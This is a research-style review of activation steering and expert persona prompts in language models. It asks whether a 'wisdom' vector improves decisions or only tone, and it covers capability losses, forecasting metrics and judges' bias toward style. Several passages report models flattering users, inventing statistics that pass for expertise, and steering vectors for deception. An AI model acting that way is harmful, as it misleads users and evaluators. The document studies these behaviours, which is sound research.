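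The model might also represent whether an answer is correct, and averaging would preserve that difference. But steering the model towards the state that usually accompanies correct answers doesn't determine which answer is correct. In the number game that Nwadike and colleagues studied, a contrastive vector of this kind spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected.

What a vector for wisdom can do depends largely on how its examples are produced. In the persona-vector method, the model writes them after a prompt to show the trait or its opposite. If a prompt to be wise makes the model account for how long a site will be in use and then calculate the risk, adding the vector may trigger the same procedure without the prompt. If the prompt changes only the model's tone, the vector can contain little more than tone. A second model scores the examples, and it could make this problem worse if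 it rates wisdom by how an answer sounds.

The experimenter could instead have the model read answers that wise people wrote. The vector would then reflect only the differences the model detects while reading. With either kind of example, a wisdom vector mostly captures manner, plus any relevant ability the model already uses when asked or when reading good answers.

A vector trained on a reward for correct decisions might do better, but it would still add the same thing in every case.

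### When people already know better

People often act foolishly in matters they understand well, because they are in a hurry or have too much at stake. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) describes the tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about one's own. The paradox is named after the biblical King Solomon, who was known for wise advice but made disastrous choices in his own life. If wisdom often fails in this way, a change of disposition could bring out competence that is already there.

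Experiments on self-distancing, or looking at one's own situation as an outsider would, give this view some support. In *Boosting wisdom* (2012), Kross and Grossmann asked people to think about their career prospects in a recession, or about their candidate losing the 2008 US presidential election. Those who took a distant view were more intellectually humble and more aware that circumstances change. In the election experiment, they were also more willing to join a discussion group with members of both parties. In the University of Michigan's *Cultivating wisdom*, Kross noted that relatively simple manipulations produced these changes.

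In a 2014 study of 104 students in romantic relationships, Grossmann and Kross asked some to imagine that their own partner had been unfaithful and others to imagine that a close friend's partner had. The students then rated how much they needed more information, how important it was to look for a compromise and how far they had considered other people's perspectives. They also listed ways the situation might develop. Those who thought about a friend scored about one standard deviation higher on the combined measure.

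A second experiment, with 120 students, tested whether distance could remove this gap. Some students thought about their own situation using "I" and "me", while others used their own name and "he" or "she". Those who used their own name scored about as high as students who thought about a friend. A third experiment found the same pattern in adults aged 20 to 40 and adults aged 60 to 80, and the older group was no wiser about personal conflicts.

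The effect can outlast the instruction. In *Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021), 149 people in Canada kept a diary for four weeks, describing a social event each day and referring to themselves in either the first or the third person. Before and after the four weeks, they wrote about a recent conflict without being told to use the third person. Wise reasoning increased in the third-person group. A week-long experiment, which added a group with no instruction about pronouns, gave a similar result.

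These experiments resemble steering in that everyone receives the same instruction, to call themselves by name, and it gives them no information about their relationships. Any better reasoning that follows must come from abilities they already had. *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox* offers a similar explanation, linking poorer reasoning about one's own conflicts to being less able to look beyond oneself.

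The size of the gap is less certain. In *Do bystanders always see more than the players?*, Lin, Zheng and Wang (2023) combined 20 samples from six studies and found an average gap of 0.32 standard deviations between reasoning about others' conflicts and one's own. With a gap that size, a random person thinking about someone else's problem would score higher than a random person thinking about their own in about 59% of pairs. The gap was 0.48 in samples of under 100 people and 0.22 in larger ones. Small studies with weak results may have gone unpublished, which would inflate the average, but Lin and colleagues had too few studies to check. In Cheng, Jia and colleagues' *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026), the gap was larger among American than Chinese participants, but the difference was not statistically significant.

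The way the experiments measured wisdom matters more for steering. In the diary study, raters scored answers on how often or how deeply they mentioned themes such as humility, and didn't assess whether the reasoning was correct. In the infidelity experiments, students who considered compromise important scored as wiser, although leaving an unfaithful partner may sometimes be the better decision. The results are therefore good evidence that a simple instruction can change how people reason, but weaker evidence that it leads them to better decisions.

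### Does a change of approach make people more accurate?

Forecasting gives more direct evidence, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 people who estimated the probabilities of world events over two years. One of the 199 questions was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Some forecasters were consistently more accurate than others, so luck alone does not explain the results.

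| Characteristic or condition | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

Actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs, is the trait in the table that is most clearly a disposition, and it has the weakest correlation. Intelligence and knowledge, which are closer to competence, have stronger correlations. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were more intelligent than average and rated their own open-mindedness on a short questionnaire.

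Mellers and colleagues assigned people to teams and training at random, so teamwork and training very probably caused some of the improvement. But both gave forecasters more than a new attitude. Team members gave each other news articles and criticism of their reasoning, which a fixed vector cannot provide, and the training taught methods such as comparing an event with similar past cases.

Open-mindedness may improve accuracy by leading people to collect more information. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* reports this pattern in three studies where people estimated uncertain quantities. A vector that makes a model ask the user for a missing fact could help in the same way, because the user's answer would give the model information specific to each case. The model would still have to recognise which fact is missing and use it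 properly.

Another group of experiments tested a fixed instruction much like self-distancing. In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić had people estimate a quantity, then estimate it again from the perspective of someone they often disagree with. Across five experiments with 6,425 adults, the average of these two estimates was more accurate than the average of two ordinary guesses. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’*, taking the perspective of a friend they often agreed with worked no better than guessing again.

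*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* later reported three experiments with 2,884 people in which the instruction helped with difficult questions but did harm with easier ones. For example, suppose the right answer is 50 and the disagreeing estimate is 80. Someone whose first estimate was 30 ends up with an average of 55, so the error falls from 20 to 5. Someone whose first estimate was 48 ends up with an average of 64, so the error grows from 2 to 14.

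*From inner diversity to outer crowds* likewise finds that this instruction spread out people's estimates but did not make crowds more accurate on average. As with the flood barriers, the same push helps in some cases and hurts in others, so knowing when to apply it takes judgement.

### Which view is right for a given model?

The human experiments don't show that language models have unused wisdom, because a model isn't reasoning while upset about an unfaithful partner. But a model could underperform for other reasons. It may tell users what they want to hear, or answer before working through the problem. It may also imitate people of ordinary judgement when its weights could support better judgement, much as Karvonen's chess network seems to have played weakly after random moves. A vector that changes such habits could improve the model's decisions as well as its tone.

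An experimenter can start by testing a model on the parts of a decision separately. In the flood barrier example, the parts are calculating the chance of a flood over ten years and comparing the expected loss with the cost of the barriers. If the model does both correctly when asked but rarely does so unprompted, it mainly lacks the disposition, and steering may be enough. If it fails even with clear instructions and room to write out its working, steering it toward a wiser manner probably won't help, although the failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

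The experimenter can then change one fact at a time. At a yearly risk of 2%, a barrier is worth building if the site will be in use for at least six years; at 4%, three years is enough. If steering has released competence, the model's advice should change near these thresholds. If steering has only made the model more cautious, the model will also recommend more barriers at sites that will soon close.

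The answer may differ between subjects within one model. A model might be able to combine flood risks but be poor at predicting how a hurt friend will respond to an apology. The same wisdom vector could then improve its advice about flood barriers while making its advice about friendship sound wiser without making it more likely to work.

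## What happens to a model's abilities when it is steered or given an expert persona?

Adding a steering vector usually lowers a model's accuracy on tasks unrelated to the trait it targets, and the loss tends to grow with the vector's strength. An expert persona in the prompt often makes answers more detailed but has only a small and inconsistent effect on accuracy. In a few experiments, steering has made models more truthful or more accurate. Those gains need the closest examination because the vector could have added an ability.

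### Steering within a loss budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj looked for the most effective steering that kept a model's loss of ability within a set limit. The experiment used four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each and contrastive vectors for seven behaviours, including agreeing with users, refusing requests, making things up and preferring an immediate reward. For each vector, Raj first chose the layer where it changed the behaviour most, then the strength that changed it most without exceeding the limit. The limit applied to three multiple-choice tests: MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects), ARC-Challenge (science) and HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of an everyday event).

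Raj then fixed the layer and strength and repeated the measurements on new questions. Adding or subtracting each vector gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

| Permitted loss on each test | Combinations where any steering fitted the budget | Of these, held up on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

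At the strictest budget, the change in behaviour persisted in 23 of the 24 cases, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss.

The 1-point result partly reflects the size of the tests. A setting passed only if its confidence interval excluded a loss larger than the budget. Suppose steering changes 4% of a model's answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The model has lost no accuracy, but the margin of error is about 1 point, so the setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time.

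Losses were larger on tasks the budget did not cover. With settings chosen under the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. The fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, since Raj used just 64 problems. The loss was probably larger in part because small drops in accuracy at each step add up over a written solution.

Prompting often changes behaviour with less damage to the model than steering does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. It measured how strongly each method made a model express a chosen concept and how it affected the model's language, abilities and safety. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the best prompting method without causing more damage overall. The table gives some results for the smaller model on 50 concepts, scored from 0 to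 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance to the request | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Trained vector | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Yang and colleagues added the vectors at a single layer, and another layer might have given better results. One practical advantage of steering is that an experimenter can adjust its strength continuously.

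The losses can be much larger than those Raj reported. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that changes activations along several interpretable directions at once. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions.

| Condition | Accuracy, 8 billion weights | Accuracy, 70 billion weights |
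|---|---|---|
| No style requested | 64% | 86% |
| Prompt asking for the style | 66% | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 46% | 73% |
| Both | 53% | 79% |

Prompting for the same styles did not reduce accuracy on average, so the styles themselves do not prevent a model from answering correctly. The loss from steering also varied between styles. In the smaller model, steering towards concise answers left accuracy at 61%, while steering towards "educational" answers cut it to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required format, so these scores may understate the steered models' knowledge.

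### Which traits respond to steering

Steering is better at changing a model's tendencies than at making it behave like a particular kind of person. In their comparison of steering with prompting, Bas and Novak sorted 50 behaviours into five kinds. A judge model scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
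| Harmful tendencies, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth kind, formatting habits, gave mixed results. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than a prompt for capital letters.

Bas and Novak explain the pattern by a difference between dispositions and knowledge. A vector can amplify a tendency, but it is poor at supplying the specific facts and vocabulary an identity requires. Two of their more extreme results fit this explanation. Steering made Llama invent things far more than prompting did, by over 60 points, but the steered model's portrayal of a doctor scored roughly 40 to 60 points below the prompted one. Any false statement counts as inventing things, whereas portraying a doctor requires particular content that changes with the question.

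The steered answers also scored much lower for relevance to the question, at 44 out of 100 against 79 for prompted answers. The behaviour scores therefore don't measure whether an answer was useful, and nobody checked whether the "doctor" gave correct medical advice.

Competence traits may also respond weakly to steering because their scores start high, as in the survey by Zeng and colleagues. Sprejer and colleagues similarly found that their unsteered models already wrote in an analytical and professional style on academic questions.

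The difference between dispositions and identities may depend partly on the model. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) made vectors for six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer and a law professor. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding a vector increased the share of coherent answers fully in role by up to 23 points, and steering at best matched a role prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the increase was at most 7 points, and steering fell about 20 points short of the prompt. The Llama vectors were just as stable and distinct as Qwen's, so a model can represent a role clearly along a direction that hardly affects what it writes.

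Steering may also affect larger models less. *Persona Matters* (2026) reports that trait vectors changed the judged quality of short answers by 0.172 on average in Qwen3-4B but by only 0.021 in Qwen3-32B. In the smaller model, the "serious" and "factual" vectors were among those that lowered quality most. Vectors had almost no effect on a factual science task about how substances cross cell membranes, but a much larger effect on literary analysis.

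### Expert personas given by prompt

People often begin a prompt with a line such as "You are a world-class physicist". The line contains no physics and stays the same for every question, so any gain in accuracy must come from what the model already knows. But unlike a steering vector, the line is text, which the model can attend to differently on each question.

The newest evaluation, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026), compares eight models' answers to real users' requests with and without the role the user had assigned. Another model scored each answer's depth of expertise, and a program checked whether it followed explicit instructions, such as a required number of sentences. The table gives the change in percentage points for five of the models.

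| Model | Depth of expertise | Following explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |

Depth increased in seven of the eight models, and in one example the extra depth was substantial. A user asked for a way to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic statistical procedure. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, it also warned that the large amounts of fluid normally used to treat sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. Those four words can't have supplied that medical knowledge, so the persona must have drawn out knowledge the model already had.

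It is unclear whether the answers became more correct. The main judge gave most models higher marks for correctness with a persona, but the average effect changed sign when Ji and colleagues used judges from other model families. Persona answers also contained more unsupported details, mostly because they elaborated more. A third of 321 such failures by the largest Qwen model involved invented or unsupported statistics, which a reader could easily take as signs of expertise.

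Tests with an answer key measure accuracy more clearly. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions from MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a revised subset, as an expert in each question's subject. On MMLU-Redux, the largest model in one family gained the most accuracy.

| Model | No role | Expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.4% | 76.7% |
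| Qwen3-14B | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4% | 85.2% |

Zhuang and colleagues propose that a role helps only if the model understands the role and the knowledge that belongs to it. The trend with model size supports this, and we would expect it if roles elicit existing knowledge, because larger models know more to begin with. Part of the effect is unrelated to expertise, though. When they gave Llama3-8B the same role instruction in Khmer instead of English, its accuracy on the subset fell from 53.9% to 24.9%.

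In an earlier experiment, reported in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that a very short expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. They suggest that the persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They also asked Mistral-7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only a pair of ones falls short, so the answer is 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it miscounted the outcomes and answered incorrectly.

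The same personas raised a judge model's scores for longer answers in several categories. Scores for science and engineering rose by 0.6 on a ten-point scale, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a more structured format rather than to added knowledge. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that, across 1,140 open questions and 38 expert roles, personas made answers seem more expert but less clear. They worked best for requests for advice and in fields such as medicine and psychology. Advice depends most on judgement, and a judge model has the least to check it against.

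One result from Hu and colleagues is close to a direct test of elicitation. A "safety monitor" persona increased the share of harmful requests that ordinary chat models refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. The researchers also tried personas on models that had learned to reason by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. The distillation data contained no examples of refusing, and training on it had apparently erased the original models' learned refusals. These models refused none of the requests with any persona. The persona increased refusals only in models whose weights still supported them.

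Almost any persona improved the distilled models' reasoning and programming, but an expert in the right subject helped little more than a random one. Hu and colleagues think any long, structured text at the start triggers the reasoning habits the models learned in distillation.

Putting relevant expertise in the prompt can help a model far more than calling it an expert. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), GPT-5.6-Terra passed 9 of 40 difficult proof tasks with the standard prompt, and also 9 when the prompt suggested a general direction, such as looking for an invariant (a property that stays the same under certain changes). It passed 22 when the prompt explained how the problem was constructed and gave a strategy for solving it. Neither a persona nor a fixed vector can provide such information about a particular problem.

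### When steering makes a model more truthful or accurate

Steering can improve a model's answers, and Raj's vectors for making things up are a good example. Subtracting such a vector should make a model more truthful. Raj tested this on 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had not used these questions to build or tune the vectors. The average probability of the true answer rose by 9 percentage points in Llama 2, 5 in Mistral and 4 in Llama 3.1. It fell by 2 points in Qwen2.5, which could be chance.

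A single vector can't contain the answers to 150 unrelated questions, so the models must have already stored many of them but given too much weight to familiar falsehoods. In one example that Raj selected, the question was which Western countries have shorter paid holidays than the United States. Unsteered, Llama 3.1 partly accepted the false premise. Subtracting the vector made it more likely to reject the premise, and it used facts already stored in its weights to reply that Americans generally have shorter holidays and to name countries with longer ones.

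This gain did not carry over reliably to free text. A judge model scored each model's answers to 24 open questions from 0 to 4 for invented content. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with the vector added or subtracted, so even steering away from invention slightly increased it. Steering against sycophancy worked better, lowering the score for agreeing with the user from 2.29 to 1.35. Here too, the model needs no new ability, because it only has to state the view it would have given if the user hadn't expressed an opinion. However, disagreeing more often is an improvement only when the user is wrong.

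An older method, Inference-Time Intervention, finds directions in a model's activations that accompany true statements, then shifts the activations along them. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio, 2025) reports that this method improved scores on both TruthfulQA and MMLU. Again, this is probably because the models represented the truth better than they expressed it.

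Potertì and colleagues built contrastive vectors for 29 occupations, such as chemist and lawyer, and report better MMLU scores in the matching subjects. They built the chemist vector, for example, by contrasting questions a chemist might ask with general requests. The vector may therefore mainly make a model treat a question as a chemistry question, which could help it retrieve relevant knowledge.

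Potertì and colleagues' method of choosing vectors probably exaggerates the gain. For each occupation, they tried many layers and positions and kept the one that scored best on the same questions used to report the result. Law, for example, had only 200 questions. Suppose a useless vector changes 10% of the answers at random, with changes for better and worse equally likely. Accuracy then typically moves by about 2 points, but the best of 100 independent vectors would appear to gain more than 5. They also required that removing the direction should not improve the score, which makes a chance result less likely but does not rule it out.

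Sampedro Mazon and colleagues describe another gain, from an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) on roles such as a mathematics teacher. Wang's team built a vector from interpretable features that a role prompt activates, and scored answers to arithmetic and commonsense questions for correctness. In most settings, the vector led to higher scores than the role prompt. A teacher's role might lead a model to show its working, similar to how the trained vectors described earlier raised mathematics scores partly by changing how a solution begins.

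Weak steering can improve abilities that seem unrelated to the steered concept. Yang and colleagues saw such improvements on some of their tests. Reversing the vector removed the gains or turned them into losses, so they depended on the vector's direction and didn't come just from disturbing the model slightly. They suspect that the vectors also contained parts of other concepts. If so, a vector for one trait may sometimes bring out an ability that its designer wasn't looking for.

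Results showing no loss need a similar check. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that its personality-steering method preserved or slightly improved scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA. The method adjusts the steering strength for each input, and on MMLU the strength was near zero. This is a sensible way to avoid damage, but it doesn't show that strong personality steering would have been harmless.

### Conscientiousness, planning and patience

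None of the experiments above adds a vector for wisdom or calibration (matching confidence to accuracy) and then scores the model's decisions for correctness. The closest substitutes are conscientiousness, planning and a preference for later rewards.

In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models towards high and low versions of five personality traits. They did this by increasing the activity of some MLP neurons and suppressing others, rather than by adding a vector to the residual stream. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten versions improved instruction following, by 11 to 15 points on average. All ten also reduced accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, including high conscientiousness, the trait closest to taking care. Low extraversion reduced it the most, by 39.5 points.

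Models followed instructions better when steered towards either high or low conscientiousness, so the trait's meaning can't be the main reason for the improvement. Across all the tests, scores with high and low conscientiousness differed by 6.3 points on average, and high usually did better. On BBH, both did worse than the unsteered models, but an experimenter who compared only the two steered versions might conclude that conscientiousness improves reasoning. Chen and colleagues also found that the effects on reasoning almost disappeared in a model with 14 billion weights.

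*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) describes persona vectors for reasoning models, including a "strategic planner" and an "arbiter". In one example, the researchers added the arbiter vector partway through a solution, and the model committed to an answer and stopped reasoning. Stopping early saves time if the answer is right but prevents the model from finding its mistake if it is wrong, so the vector's value depends on how well the model has already reasoned.

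The patience test in *How Far Can You Steer?* sounds the most like a test of foresight. Each question offers a choice between an immediate reward and a later one, and the score is the probability that the model gives to the immediate reward. Steering that lowers this score changes the model's preference, but the test doesn't measure foresight because the model doesn't have to predict what will happen or how likely it is.

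Waiting for a larger reward is also wise only in some cases. Most people should probably prefer $150 in a year to $100 now, but few should wait ten years for $101. As with added caution about flood barriers, a vector that favours waiting would improve the first decision and worsen the second, unless the frozen weights already compare the size of the reward with the length of the wait.

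## How can one test whether a steered model has become wiser?

An experimenter can score a steered model's answers in two ways. A judge rates how wise each answer sounds, and the experimenter compares each answer with an outcome or a best choice that is known independently. If steering raises only the first score, the model sounds wiser but isn't right more often.

Researchers usually measure the steered trait and the model's ability on different answers. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation* (2026), for example, a model judge scores open answers for honesty or compassion and for fluency, while benchmarks such as MMLU test for lost ability. This design can detect damage, but it can't show whether the high-scoring answers gave good advice.

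One can test a steered model on three kinds of task with known answers. Forecasting questions whose outcomes have since become known test foresight. Decision problems with a best choice that one can calculate, such as where to build flood barriers, test judgement. Planning tasks that need a set number of steps test whether the model can complete a chain of inference. None of these tasks tests whether the model has good aims.

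### The Brier score

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (p − o)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is f, the expected score is

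q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when f equals q. For an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while an overly cautious forecast of 50% and an overconfident forecast of 90% both have an expected score of 0.25.

In this invented example, a vector makes a model write more thoughtfully and lowers each of its probabilities by 10 percentage points. A judge rates the wisdom of each answer from 0 to 10.

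| Outcome | Forecast before | Forecast after | Judged wisdom before | Judged wisdom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 80% | 70% | 5 | 8 |
| Did not happen | 70% | 60% | 6 | 8 |
| Happened | 40% | 30% | 5 | 7 |
| Did not happen | 30% | 20% | 6 | 9 |
| **Average rating** | | | **5.5** | **8.0** |
| **Brier score** | **0.245** | **0.245** | | |

The ratings rise for every answer, but the forecasts are no more accurate overall. Two improve, and the other two get worse by the same total amount.

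A test needs many questions because useful gains can be small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* puts the yearly improvement in leading models at about 0.015 Brier points. If the difference in squared error between steered and unsteered forecasts has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.01 with 100 questions, which is too large to detect a gain of 0.015 reliably. With 900 questions, the standard error is about 0.003, which is small enough.

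*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of models on questions that both have answered, so neither gets easier questions. It also compares their scores with the score from always predicting the base rate, which is how often such events happen. If 5% of the events in a set happen, someone who predicts 5% every time scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the individual cases.

### How style sways judges

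Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, ran something close to the two-score test on people. In a geopolitical forecasting tournament, forecasters had rated how useful other forecasters' explanations were, without seeing the probabilities. Across 5,190 explanations, the average rating correlated only 0.07 with forecast accuracy but 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was essentially unrelated to accuracy.

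Chance affects the accuracy of any single forecast, so even a good judge's ratings would correlate only modestly with it. But when a language model checked the same explanations for 60 reasoning patterns, a score based on those patterns had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. In a second dataset, with different raters and 42,809 explanations, human ratings of helpfulness correlated slightly better with accuracy than the pattern score did (0.19 versus 0.16). Human ratings therefore contain some information about accuracy, but how much depends on the raters and what they are asked to rate.

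Length also affects how much people trust a model. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports that people who read a model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedging is therefore useful if it varies with the case, rather than giving every answer the same cautious tone.

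Model judges have similar weaknesses. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers in more confident and more hedged language while keeping the content the same. Six model reviewers scored the versions separately, and all six favoured the confident ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident form and 2.8% only in their hedged form. Its scores for the original papers agreed with human reviewers' scores at least as well as the reviewers' scores agreed with each other, so a model judge can agree with people and still be biased towards style.

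The hedged versions matched the originals slightly less closely in an automatic check, so small changes in meaning may explain part of the effect. But *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) also reports that model judges gave hedged interview answers lower scores even when the technical content was identical. A judge asked to rate wisdom might instead reward hedging as humility. An experimenter can test for this by giving the judge the same advice in plain and hedged wording. If steering raises the rating no more than rewording does, style alone could account for the rise.

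Judges' preferences can also differ from other measures of quality. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts preferred GPT-4o's advice on well-being to the newer GPT-5's on every measure except sycophancy. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people found a model's advice much more convincing than human advice, but neither kind of advice changed their behaviour when they had an incentive to choose well. These findings suggest that the appeal of advice is a poor substitute for checking whether it works, though the preferred advice may still have been good.

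### Forecasting tests for models

A resolved question tests foresight only if the model hasn't already learned the outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) therefore requires forecast dates after the models' training data ends. The experimenter must also keep later news out of any search results the model can use.

The best AI systems now match top human forecasters on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In Metaculus's summer 2026 forecasting tournament, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes this difference as far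 from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had trailed by 20 points.

The comparison on ForecastBench has two weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that some questions come from prediction markets and show the forecaster the current market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A steering vector could improve a model's score on such questions just by moving its forecasts closer to the price.

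Simulated worlds avoid several of these problems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) ran city, strategy and epidemic simulations to a certain point and gave 24 models a written report of the situation. It then simulated what happened next about 1,000 times with different random events. If an event happens in 300 of 1,000 runs, its true probability is about 30%, and a forecast of 50% has an avoidable error of (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. The experimenter can score answers immediately, generate worlds that no model has seen, and ask the models what would happen after a change such as a vaccination campaign.

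### Five controls

Even a real fall in forecast error may have a simpler cause than better judgement. Each control in the table tests one such explanation.

| Compare the steered model with | Explanation that this tests |
|---|---|
| A random vector of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would help |
| A plain instruction | The model would do as well if someone asked it to |
| A fixed opening phrase | The vector only changes how answers begin |
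| Unsteered answers of equal length | Longer answers impress the judge or give the model more steps |
| The best of many unsteered samples | The model already gives equally good answers, but less often |

A single random vector could help or harm by chance, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five for each setting. It also shows that a vector can outperform random ones for the wrong reason. When the researchers reversed the answer labels, the average effect fell from 4.94 on their standardised scale to about zero, which suggests that the vectors steered the model partly towards particular labels rather than towards the meaning of the answers.

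A vector for another trait, such as caution, is a useful control. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one behaviour often changed many others. If the caution vector improves decisions as much as the wisdom vector does, the experimenter has no reason to attribute the improvement to wisdom.

The instruction should describe a useful procedure, because one that only assigns a flattering role is too easy to beat. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) found that removing detailed persona descriptions did not significantly change the accuracy of GPT-4o's economic forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports that a superforecaster persona had almost no effect and that one method written by a superforecaster made forecasts worse. The experimenter should therefore try several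 instructions, choose the one that does best on practice questions, and use new questions for the comparison.

One can compare the steered model with an unsteered model whose answer begins with a supplied phrase, because the single word "To" reproduced most of one trained vector's gain in mathematics. For a forecast, the phrase might be "Events like this have usually". If the unsteered model does as well as the steered one after this opening, the vector was not necessary.

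Giving both models the same word limit controls for length better than editing their answers afterward, because cutting a long answer may remove its best argument and padding a short one adds poor text. The experimenter can also let the unsteered model write as much as the steered one and see whether its decisions improve.

For the last control, the experimenter draws perhaps 256 answers from the unsteered model and checks whether any is as good as the steered answer. If one is, steering elicited an ability the model already had, because the same weights produced an equally good answer without the vector. The vector may still be valuable, since a user who gets only one answer can't choose the best of 256.

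This control doesn't work for single yes-or-no forecasts. If a model says 10% in some samples and 90% in others, choosing the one closest to the outcome always gives a score of 0.01, even if the model can't predict the outcome. The experimenter should instead combine the samples without using the outcome, for example by taking the median. The control works better for plans with many possible answers. If a plan has ten moves with four options each and only one sequence works, 256 random guesses have about a 0.02% chance of including it.

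A gain that survives all five controls shows that the vector does something the tested alternatives do not, which is a good reason to study the model's internal steps. It doesn't prove that the vector created new computation. The unsteered model may produce the right plan once in 10,000 attempts, or a better instruction may bring it out. The vector may also have switched on a procedure that the weights contain but ordinary text never activates.

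### A constant shift or better inference?

The pattern of changes across cases also helps to tell a new habit from better inference. Suppose that steering adds the same amount δ to every forecast, as in the invented example, and let b be the average of p − o before steering. The Brier score then changes by

2bδ + δ².

The best possible shift is δ = −b, which lowers the score by b². In the example, the average forecast was 55% and half the events happened, so b is 0.05 and a constant shift could lower the score by at most 0.0025. Any larger improvement would require moving different forecasts by different amounts.

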